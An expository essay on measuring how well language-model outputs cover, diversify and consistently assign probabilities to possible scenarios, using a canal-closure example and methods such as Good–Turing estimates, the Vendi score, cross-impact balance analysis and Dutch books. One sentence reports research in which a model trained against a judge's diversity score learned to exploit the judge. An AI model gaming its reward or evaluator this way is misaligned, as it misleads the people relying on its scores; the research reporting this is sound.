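The canal case shows how far these estimates can be from the number of possible answers. Suppose a model gives RK 12 times in 20 replies, PK four times, and CW and CK twice each. No answer appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total is four. If the model never gives PW, the fifth possible answer, a thousand more replies will leave both estimates unchanged and its true coverage at 4/5.

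Recent work applies these methods to language models on a larger scale. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have, because a small sample usually misses some. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how much a model knows about a subject. They ask the same question many times, discard invalid answers, merge repeats and count how often each item appears. They then use a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many more items would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

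In one test they asked nine models for the names of human diseases, sending 3,000 requests for 50 names each. They checked the answers against a medical database of 11,872 diseases, so this is a rare case in which an estimate can be compared with a long reference list. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Estimated total as a share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
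| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 64% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 686 | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 3% |

Li and colleagues interpret the estimated totals as the models' internal knowledge. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that a small Llama model's knowledge covers nearly three times as many diseases as GPT-4o's, and that Gemini's covers almost none beyond the 298 it named. More likely, Gemini gives much the same list each time and would recognise many other diseases if asked about them. Similarly, models in Hou and Tang's puzzle tests could find solutions that they rarely gave.

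Other results in the study fit this explanation. Clearer instructions and a higher temperature both raised the estimates for mathematical theorems, although neither adds to what a model knows. Li and colleagues also asked models to invent a dream job 1,000 times. The estimated totals ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-V3 to 3,386 for the small Llama model, even though the number of imaginable jobs is the same for both.

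To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but they extended the visible sample by at most three times its size. The totals in the table extend it by 100 times, so this check provides little evidence of how accurate those totals are.

### Do readers notice what is missing?

Experiments from the 1970s suggest that it is difficult to spot the gaps in a list by reading it. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. One tree showed reasons why a car might not start, and people judged how often each branch would be to blame. Some people saw a version with several major branches removed. They should have added the share of the missing branches to the branch labelled "all other problems", but they added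 only a small part of it.

Suppose someone who sees all five possibilities in the canal case would give CK 15% and PW 10%. If the list shows only RK, PK, CW and "something else", that person should give "something else" at least 25%. The fault-tree results suggest that most people would give it much less.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. The model's canal list includes RK twice in different words, which might likewise make RK seem more important to the freight company, although the experiment split a branch into different parts rather than repeating it. The participants judged diagrams of familiar machines, so the size of the effect could differ for scenarios written by a language model.

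### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists may have the same difficulty with theories. They often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, a method philosophers call eliminative inference (Konstantinou, 2022, a seminar handout on the work of the philosopher Kyle Stanford). This method is reliable only if the true explanation was among the candidates, and the physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that anyone could ever claim to have imagined every hypothesis.

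Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) makes a historical case for this doubt. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted one. Darwin, for example, supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the same parts in the offspring. By Stanford's account, he never considered that parent and offspring might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford argues that today's scientists are therefore probably missing serious alternatives too.

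Philosophers disagree about how much Stanford's argument proves. Anjan Chakravartty called it a red herring, but Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, replies that it reveals something important because it helps explain why science falls short when it does. Other critics object that one scientist's failure to think of a theory doesn't mean the whole scientific community will fail, and Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds the replies to this objection unconvincing. The objection also supports pooling, since a group can think of possibilities that individual members miss. Stanford accepts that elimination often works in everyday life, where people have good reason to think they have considered every serious possibility. A list of possibilities for six months at one canal is closer to that situation than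 a list for the port in 2040.

Counting repeats can't detect an idea that nobody in the sample can think of, because the method relies on rare ideas appearing once or twice, and such an idea never appears.

### What "something else" can do

A list can allow for missing possibilities by including a catch-all, an entry such as "something else" that holds the probability of everything not listed. Suppose the freight company gives RK 50%, PK 20%, CW 20% and "something else" 10%, then learns that the canal will stay fully closed, which rules out RK and PK. Without a catch-all, CW would rise to 100%. With one, CW rises from 20% to 67% and "something else" from 10% to 33%, which is a useful warning because the unlisted CK is still possible.

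The 33% is only a rough figure because it assumes that the news ruled out nothing in the catch-all, but the unlisted possibilities included PW, which the closure also rules out. To update a probability properly, one has to know how well the possibility fits the new evidence, and nobody can work that out for a possibility nobody has described.

A Good–Turing estimate of 10% means that the model's next reply has a 10% chance of being new. It doesn't give the probability of the catch-all, which is the chance that events will take an unlisted course, because the model's replies may seldom include a likely event or often include an unlikely one.

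A catch-all such as "something else" should also not count towards coverage. It includes anything the list leaves out, so a model that gave only that answer would score 100% without identifying anything the company could prepare for.

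## How different are the possibilities from one another?

Diversity is how much the possibilities in a set differ from one another. An evaluator can calculate it without a list or estimate of everything the set could have included, which coverage requires. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a difference, and the common measures define it in very different ways.

### Words, embeddings and contradictions

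The simplest measures count word sequences. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set divided by the total number of n-word sequences. In the canal case, it ranks two pairs of scenarios in the wrong order. Scenarios 1 and 2 both describe RK, but the pair scores 27/27 = 100% because none of its 27 two-word sequences is repeated. The canal is shut in scenario 4 and open in scenario 5, but that pair scores only 14/19 = 74% because both sentences begin with "The canal is" and end with "insurers have pulled out".

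Embeddings should do better because they capture meaning. The usual score is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance over all pairs of scenarios. Suppose an ideal embedding gave identical scenarios a distance of 0 and all other pairs a distance of 1. One of the ten canal pairs is identical, so the mean would be 0.9.

One odd reply can raise the average distance between replies even when the rest are near-copies. The training method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore rewards each reply for its distance from the closest other reply. But if every idea appears exactly twice, each reply has an identical neighbour and the score is zero, however many ideas there are. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested a measure of this kind on sets of four sentences. Sets with two sentences and a paraphrase of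 each scored 3.1 on average. Sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence scored 9.5, although they also contained only two ideas.

Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, look for contradictions instead. They use a classifier that labels one sentence as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. They run it on every pair in both directions and subtract the number of implications from the number of contradictions to get the score. The canal scenarios make 20 ordered pairs. A classifier that made no mistakes would label the two RK scenarios as implying each other (−2) and all the other pairs as contradictions (+18), for a score of 16 out of a possible 20.

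Measuring difference by contradiction works well for scenarios for the same date, since only one of them can come true. It works less well for explanations, because two causes can operate at once, and hardly at all for options. For example, a street stunt and a recipe contest are very different ways to advertise a drink, but the pair scores 0 because they don't contradict each other.

### Counting distinct meanings

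An evaluator can also group similar replies and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts with many good answers, treats two replies as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

They labelled 1,000 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on them. The classifier compares each new reply with one member of every existing group. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. An error rate of 21% is fairly high for this procedure, because a single false match puts a new idea in an existing group.

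The canal list has four distinct meanings: RK, PK, CW and RW. NoveltyBench also has a utility score that takes quality and order into account. It assumes that a user who has read one reply asks for another with probability 0.8, so the reply in position i has a weight of 0.8^(i−1):

utility = Σ (weight × quality of each new reply) ÷ Σ (all weights)

Each new possibility gets a quality score from 1 to 10, and a repeat gets 0. The canal list loses 24% of the maximum score because its second item is a repeat. It would lose 12% if the repeat were fifth.

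The two scores can rank models differently. With ten replies per prompt, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 distinct meanings, the most of the 20 models in the study, but its utility was only 2.8, presumably because many of its replies were poor. Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.7 distinct meanings and had the highest utility, 4.6. GPT-4o averaged 2.9, with a utility of 3.3. All these models are now old.

### The Vendi score

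Counting groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of possibilities belongs in the same group. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score (*The Vendi Score*, 2022) allows for partial similarity.

It adapts a formula from ecology. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of a forest, the effective number of species is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A forest with four equally common species scores 4. If one species makes up 97% of the trees and the other three make up 1% each, the forest scores about 1.2, because nearly all the trees are one species.

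Ideas don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair. With the same ideal similarities as before, the canal matrix is:

| | RK | RK again | PK | CW | RW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RK again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to divide every entry by 5, the number of scenarios, and find the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of numbers v, not all zero, satisfies (K/5)v = λv. Here they are easy to find:

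- v = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), so λ = 0.4.
- v = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) becomes all zeros, so λ = 0.
- A list with a single 1 in the third, fourth or fifth place shrinks to a fifth of its size, so λ = 0.2 three times.

For any suitable similarity function, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares. In this case they are the shares of the four groups, since two of the five scenarios are RK and the others appear once each. The score is

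exp(−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2)) ≈ 3.8

The list is as diverse as a list of about 3.8 completely unrelated scenarios. The figure is below 4 because RK takes up twice as much of the list as each of the others.

As the number of different ideas in a list grows, the Vendi score keeps rising after the mean distance levels off. Suppose a long list divides evenly among m unrelated ideas. Two random members share an idea with probability 1/m, so the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 20 ideas to 40 raises the mean distance only from 0.95 to 0.975 but doubles the Vendi score.

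However, the result depends heavily on the similarities. If two scenarios count as half similar when they share one of their two states, as PK and RK do because insurers keep their cover in both, the canal score drops to 3.1. Real embeddings of texts on one topic may be much more similar than that. Five different scenarios with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score only 1.9, so an "effective number" of 1.9 doesn't mean that a reader would find fewer than two ideas.

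RW, the impossible scenario, raises every one of these scores. The table uses the ideal similarities and a perfect classifier:

| Measure | All five scenarios | Without RW |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Contradiction score, per ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Distinct meanings | 4 | 3 |
| Vendi score | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Coverage | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Removing RW improves the list but worsens every diversity score. Friedman and Dieng therefore say evaluators should use the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

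### When the measures disagree

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, gave 500 story prompts to several versions of the open model Olmo 3 and collected 16 stories per prompt from each. Their lexical measure, a form of distinct-n that corrects for length, rose from 0.23 for the base model, before any post-training, to 0.80 for the fully trained reasoning version, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who used only the lexical measure would conclude that post-training had made the stories far more varied, which is the opposite of what the embedding distances suggest.

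The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 to about 2.6, but Karouzos and colleagues calculated it from the same embeddings, so it doesn't independently confirm the fall. They interpret the results as varied wording for the same content, which is probably mostly right. However, their lexical measure pools the words of all 16 stories, so a base model that repeated itself within a story would also get a low score. The trained model also still scored 1.12 on their contradiction measure, where a score above 1 means that the stories contradict one another on balance. Those contradictions could be differences in plot, or only in details such as the hero's job.

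Different measures of diversity can agree moderately well. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared measures based on word sequences, embeddings and a model judge across 60 experimental conditions, and found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 between them, where 1 is perfect agreement. The measures agreed less on individual sets of ten replies, so a diversity score is safer for comparing two methods over many prompts than for grading one list of scenarios.

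### Testing the measures against people

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, devised the test that much of the later work builds on. They asked crowd workers to write five replies that differed as much as possible in content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. One low-diversity set answers the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with five ways of saying "not much". A good measure of content should score the first kind of set higher than the second. Other workers rated the same sets, and the rank correlations with the true type of set were:

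| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

In one of Tevet and Berant's tests of diversity measures, human ratings did best and word counts did worst. In another, they varied a model's temperature, and distinct-n tracked the temperature more closely than human ratings did. They took this to suggest that temperature mostly changes the form of the text, not its content.

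Later measures came closer to the human ratings. On the replies to comments, a version of the contradiction score that uses the classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, though Stasaski and Hearst note that its margin of error overlaps with those of the embeddings. When they also counted "neither" as a difference, the correlation dropped to 0.24.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared 12 measures of diversity with GPT-4o's ratings, which matched human choices about 81% of the time. For sets written by GPT-4 Turbo, the best embedding measures correctly identified the more diverse of two sets in about 81% of cases. One common word-overlap measure did so in 48%, no better than chance. On average, all 12 measures gave higher scores to low-quality sets, which included nonsense and sentences with their words shuffled, than to higher-quality ones.

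Embedding measures also differ from one another. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the texts divide among them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). In the canal list, the second RK reduces balance and RW adds variety. Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only one component changed, and checked whether 21 measures put each series in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, no measure did this reliably for all three components. The researchers advise against the popular mean pairwise distance and recommend graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, as the first choice and the Vendi score as the second. But some results changed with the embedding model, and each dataset held 10,000 sentences, so the ranking may not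 apply to a list of five scenarios.

Even a good embedding can miss the difference that matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct maths solutions used the same approach. In one case, word-sequence and embedding measures both scored two solutions with the same approach as less similar than two with different approaches. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, which hides the part that differs. In larger tests, the measures could usually distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

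GPT-5.2 did better as a judge, matching the human labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. But when Lee and colleagues trained a model to raise the judge's diversity score, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

Human judgement also has limits as a standard. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed less often about a story's genre, tone and style than about its quality.

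### Counting only acceptable answers

One way to stop nonsense from raising the score is to count only acceptable outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity:

effective diversity = number of distinct meanings among valid outputs ÷ number of outputs

The canal list scores 3/5 because RW no longer counts. This score equals the coverage here only because the list and the admissible set both have five members.

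Counting only valid replies can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model gives ten replies with different meanings, three of them valid, and another gives ten valid replies with five distinct meanings. The first model scores higher on plain diversity, by ten meanings to five, but the second scores higher on effective diversity, by 5/10 to 3/10. The second model scores higher even though half of its replies are repeats and the first model never repeats a valid answer.

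Shypula and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They set 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and treated two programs as having the same meaning if they gave the same outputs. Models trained on human preferences were less diverse than base models when measured by embedding distance, but more diverse when measured by effective diversity, because far more of their programs were valid. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those of models trained only on example answers. The reversal between the two measures also appeared in creative writing, where a model judge rated quality and similarity.

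Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version for programs that counts a pair as different if only one member is valid. Under that rule, RW would still raise the canal score, from 0.83 to 0.90. Their version for creative writing avoids this by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both members.

*Forty Shades of Blue* applies the same idea in training, where a reply gets credit for being different only if its quality passes a threshold for that prompt. Without the threshold, a model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. But a threshold can also remove valuable scenarios from a set. A grader who accepted only plausible scenarios would have rejected Shell's story of the three miracles.

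### Wording, outcome and cause

The distinction that Lee and colleagues draw between phrasing and approach needs a third part for possibility sets. Two scenarios can differ in their wording, in their outcome, or in the causal driver that leads to the outcome. Suppose a model offers these three:

- A wreck keeps the canal closed.
- A strike keeps the canal closed.
- A strike leaves the canal partly open.

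The scenarios cover two outcomes and two drivers, in three combinations. Adding a reworded version of the first scenario would not increase any of these counts.

Differences in outcome and in driver both matter for scenarios, though not always equally. A company that only has to decide how many ships to reroute needs scenarios with different outcomes. If it wants early warning, it needs scenarios with different drivers, because it might watch salvage work for one and wage talks for another.

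When the possibilities are explanations, they all have to account for the same observation. A second explanation is useful only if it proposes a different cause, or if it proposes a different way the same cause worked and an experiment could tell the two apart.

Options should differ in what the company would do and in what each one depends on. For example, bookings with two carriers would both fail if the carriers use the same alternative route and a storm hits it.

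A single embedding distance mixes all of these differences together. The Vendi score accepts any suitable similarity function, so an evaluator could label each scenario's outcome and driver, then calculate one score for outcomes and another for drivers. In the example above, both scores would be about 1.9, because two of the three scenarios share an outcome and two share a driver.

### A diverse set can still miss a lot

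Suppose the model had given the freight company only RK and CW. These share neither state, so their mean distance is 1.0, the highest possible. If pairs that share one state again count as half similar, the complete list of five admissible scenarios has a mean distance of 0.7, because many of its pairs share a state. Mean distance therefore ranks the shorter list higher, even though it covers only two of the five scenarios. The Vendi score ranks the lists correctly, at 2.0 and 3.5, but it can fail in other ways. For example, a list of six unrelated reasons for CW would score 6 if compared by driver, while covering only one of the five outcomes.

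Karouzos and colleagues raise the same problem for questions on which people disagree. A model's answers could stay widely varied but lose a whole viewpoint, and no diversity score would show which viewpoint was lost.

A diversity score alone also can't show whether a set is narrow by human standards. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that people converge on similar ideas without AI too, so the score for a model's outputs should be compared with a score for human ones. If the freight company's own planners would all have started with RK, a list with a Vendi score of 3.8 might still be broader than theirs.

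## Do the parts of each scenario fit together?

In the model's fifth canal scenario, the canal is fully open but insurers have pulled out (RW). This combination cannot happen, yet the scenario raised every diversity score. An internal consistency check should catch the problem because it looks for contradictions within a single scenario rather than between scenarios.

### Striking out impossible pairs

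Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis at Caltech in the late 1940s. The analyst lists the factors and the states each can take, then checks the states in pairs and strikes out every pair that can't coexist. Any combination containing one of those pairs is inconsistent. The canal table is a small example with two factors, six combinations and one impossible pair, R with W.

The method saves more work when there are more factors. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. Four of its factors had four states and one had three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 combinations but only 144 pairs to judge. Ruling out one pair of states, each from a different four-state factor, removes 768 ÷ 16 = 48 combinations.

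Some pairs contradict each other logically. For example, a bomb shelter program can't build only in the largest cities and also give everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as earthquakes paired with a strategy of preventing them. Ritchey also allows analysts to strike out pairs they consider undesirable. That makes sense for choosing a policy, but an evaluator of scenarios shouldn't do it, because undesirable futures can still happen.

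Checking pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three states. For example, if a company can afford any two of three projects but not all three, every pair passes even in a scenario where the company does all three.

Analysts can also strike out too many combinations. Ritchey warns against striking out a pair when its two factors are connected only through a third. Suppose fighting near the canal tends to drive insurers away. An analyst might strike out the pair "fully open" and "fighting nearby", even though the table already covers the effect of losing insurance. That would remove a possible future in which insurers stay despite the fighting and the canal remains fully open.

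### Adding up influences

Two states can often coexist even though one makes the other less likely. In cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, an expert scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The analyst then adds up the scores each state receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if no factor has a state with a higher total than the one in the scenario.

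As Weimer-Jehle (2009) writes it in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, a scenario z is consistent if, for every factor j and every state b that factor could take,

Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, b)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, Cᵢⱼ(a, b) is the number of points that state a of factor i gives to state b of factor j, and both sums run over all the other factors. Ties are allowed.

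For the canal, suppose an expert decides that R gives K +2 and W −2, while W gives R −2, P +1 and C +1. All other influences are 0. The totals are:

| Scenario | Points for R, P, C | Points for K, W | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RK | 0, 0, 0 | +2, −2 | Yes |
| PK | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| CK | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| PW | −2, +1, +1 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| CW | −2, +1, +1 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| RW | −2, +1, +1 | +2, −2 | No |

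Only RW fails, and it fails on both factors. R is 3 points behind P and C, and W is 4 points behind K. Weimer-Jehle uses the largest gap, here 4, as the scenario's degree of inconsistency.

The result matches the admissible set here, but the method is usually much stricter than a search for contradictions. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, and the points show who influences whom. Only two of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations are consistent under the method. But people do disagree with friends they admire, so most of the other 241 are surely possible.

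A scenario is consistent in this sense when nothing pushes any of its factors to change, which *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) calls a structural equilibrium. The freight company asked about the canal in six months, when the authority and the insurers might still be reacting to each other, so the situation may not have reached an equilibrium by then.

### One score can change the set

Suppose a second expert thinks that continued insurance makes a full reopening slightly more likely, so K gives R +1. When insurers keep their cover, R has one point and P and C have none, which makes PK and CK inconsistent. A third expert leaves that score at 0 but thinks a closed canal slightly encourages insurers to leave. C then gives W +1, which makes only CK inconsistent.

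| Change to the original matrix | Consistent scenarios | Share the model named |
|---|---|---|
| None | RK, PK, CK, PW, CW | 3/5 |
| K gives R +1 | RK, PW, CW | 2/3 |
| C gives W +1 | RK, PK, PW, CW | 3/4 |

Either change makes the model's coverage look better, even though its list is the same and the facts still allow all five scenarios. An evaluator who uses the method to define the admissible set should therefore publish the matrix along with the score.

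In larger matrices, other influences can outweigh a single point, but the totals then depend on how much a strong influence counts relative to a weak one. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* notes that the scores only rank influences by strength, while the method adds them as if they were measurements. Doubling every score doesn't change the result, because both sides of the inequality double, but changing the scores' relative sizes can. Suppose one strong influence (+2) favours reopening and two weak ones (+1 each) favour closure. The two outcomes tie at 2 points each, but if a strong influence is really worth three weak ones, reopening wins.

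### When a model fills in the matrix

The scores can come from published research, experts or an analyst's own estimates, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) got them from a language model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts on Germany's energy transition, who debated and then had to agree. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, which requires 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 scores, and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

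A reader can look up the reasons for a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. However, Ross and Ross did not compare the matrix with one from human experts. One model also played all five parts, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a score is right.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of security surveys, reports that even the most stable models gave noticeably different answers when they played the same expert again. Similarity between models and human experts was low, and zero in most cases. The six human experts also disagreed widely, so neither a model's matrix nor one person's is a secure standard. It is safer to collect several matrices and see which scenarios are consistent in all of them. In the canal case, RK, PW and CW pass under all three matrices, while whether PK and CK pass depends on the expert.

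Ross and Ross tested robustness by adding random amounts to the scores and counting how often a scenario remained consistent. These counts are easy to misread as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. If small random amounts were added to every score in the original canal matrix, RK would remain consistent in about 33% of runs, PW and CW in 25%, and PK and CK in 17%. These differences come entirely from the ties each scenario has to win. PK has to win a three-way tie (1/3) and a two-way tie (1/2), so it remains consistent in one run out of six.

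### Consistency over time

The methods so far check combinations of states, but a scenario usually also explains how those states come about. Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, treats a scenario as a sequence of events.

Each event has conditions that must hold just before it. In the simplified Shell exercise, these conditions alone don't rule out the contradiction of an embargo that stays in force after the oil cartel splits, because the cartel is united both just before the embargo starts and just before the split. Polyscene therefore also requires the cartel to be acting together in every state in the sequence where an embargo is in force.

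A canal scenario can fail in the same way. Suppose insurers cover the ships, the canal fully reopens, and then the insurers leave. Each event is possible when it happens, but the last one produces RW. The scenario would pass if the authority cut traffic just before the insurers left, because the result would then be PW.

Polyscene also has rules about causes. An action has to serve the interests of whoever takes it, respond to someone else's action, or lead to an action that does one of these. In a model of international conflict, a country can launch an all-out attack on another only after coercion between the two, such as threats or sanctions. An event that nobody chooses, such as the outbreak of war in the Shell exercise, must lead to an action by someone.

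The Shell model allows 14 sequences of at most three events, including an empty one, and only two meet all of Polyscene's criteria. In one rejected sequence, the cartel splits, war breaks out and the economy grows. This sequence violates only the rule about causes, because nobody acts in response to the war. That makes it a poor story, but a war could leave the oil market unchanged.

Polyscene counts two scenarios as different only if at least one driver ends in a different state. "War, then a split" and "a split, then war" are therefore the same scenario, and the program returns one story for each outcome. This rule would remove the repeated RK from the canal list. But it would also merge a closure caused by a wreck with one caused by a strike, unless the analyst made the cause a driver.

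The program can find every outcome its model allows within a set number of events, but it can't find events that the analyst left out. It also misses outcomes that need more events than the limit allows. In a model of the Suez Canal with at most five events, no factory ever stopped production, because a stoppage had to follow a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock.

### Contradictions in long texts

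A language model's scenarios usually come as prose, with no matrix or list of permitted events. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often models contradict themselves in fiction. They gave each model 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to find the errors. It extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of each contradiction. Results for five of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, were:

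| Model | Errors found per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors found per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Errors grew roughly in line with length, so contradictions should be rare in short scenarios. At Claude's rate, about one in 40 texts of 500 words would contain an error that the checker could find. Most errors involved facts or the timeline. Conflicting dates or times were on average about 30% of the story's length apart, which makes them easy to overlook.

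To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of the errors, and 88% of those it reported were planted. Two professional novelists found 171. But they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so more careful readers might do much better.

The test also gives little evidence of how reliable the checker is on good stories. The published percentages imply that about 72 of the checker's reports matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. That is four times the total number of errors it reported per story for GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been real errors that nobody planted.

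A checker of this kind would probably miss RW, because the sentence "The canal is fully open again, but insurers have pulled out" does not contradict itself. Its two halves conflict only under the canal authority's rule, so the freight company would have to give the checker the facts the company used to define the admissible set.

### Can a check be too strict?

A strict check may remove futures that are surprising but possible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise, such as a twist ending. The danger is greater when the removed future is harmful. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem for risk assessment, where an estimate may exceed the true risk but shouldn't fall below it. Leaving out a harmful combination because it scored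 badly could make the estimate too low.

A flagged scenario can be repaired, but the repair can remove what made it surprising. Weimer-Jehle describes a mechanical method that moves inconsistent factors to their best-supported states. For RW, changing both factors at once gives PK or CK. Changing only the one with the larger gap gives RK, and changing only the canal gives PW or CW. RW can thus turn into any of the other five scenarios, none of which keeps the idea of a busy canal without commercial insurance.

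Adding a cause can keep that idea. Suppose the authority would accept a government guarantee instead of commercial insurance. An expert could add the guarantee as a third factor that gives R +2, P −1, C −1, K −2 and W +2. These points cancel the influences that made RW fail, so every total becomes 0 and the scenario is consistent. The repaired version reads: "The canal is fully open and commercial insurers have pulled out, but a government guarantee covers the ships."

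*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) builds disruption into the method by using a different matrix for each regime, so a combination that is unstable under one set of influences can be stable under another. Ross and Ross's version keeps the same basic matrix and adds random shocks to it, and they acknowledge that it doesn't model a break in how the system works.

Adding causes to a scenario can't resolve a logical contradiction, such as a canal that is fully open and fully closed at the same moment. A writer can explain almost any other apparent conflict by adding enough causes, so those causes need scrutiny. Shell's scenario of the three miracles, for example, was internally consistent but hard to believe.

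## Do the probabilities given to the possibilities agree with one another?

The probabilities given to a set of scenarios can contradict one another even when each scenario is consistent. Suppose the freight company asks a model, in three separate conversations, how likely the canal is to be fully open, partly open or closed in six months. The answers are 55%, 30% and 30%. Each figure looks reasonable, but together they add up to 115%. They should add up to 100%, because exactly one of the three outcomes will happen.

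A set of probabilities is coherent if, taken together, they obey the laws of probability. An evaluator can check this as soon as the model answers, without waiting to learn the outcome, which makes coherence an attractive test for questions about the distant future.

### A bet that can't lose

The usual test treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. At the model's prices, the ticket for the canal fully reopening costs 0.55, and the tickets for the other two outcomes cost 0.30 each. A trader who sells a third of each ticket collects (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.30) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.383. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader will owe 1/3 ≈ 0.333 whichever outcome occurs, and is certain to make a profit of 0.05.

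A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

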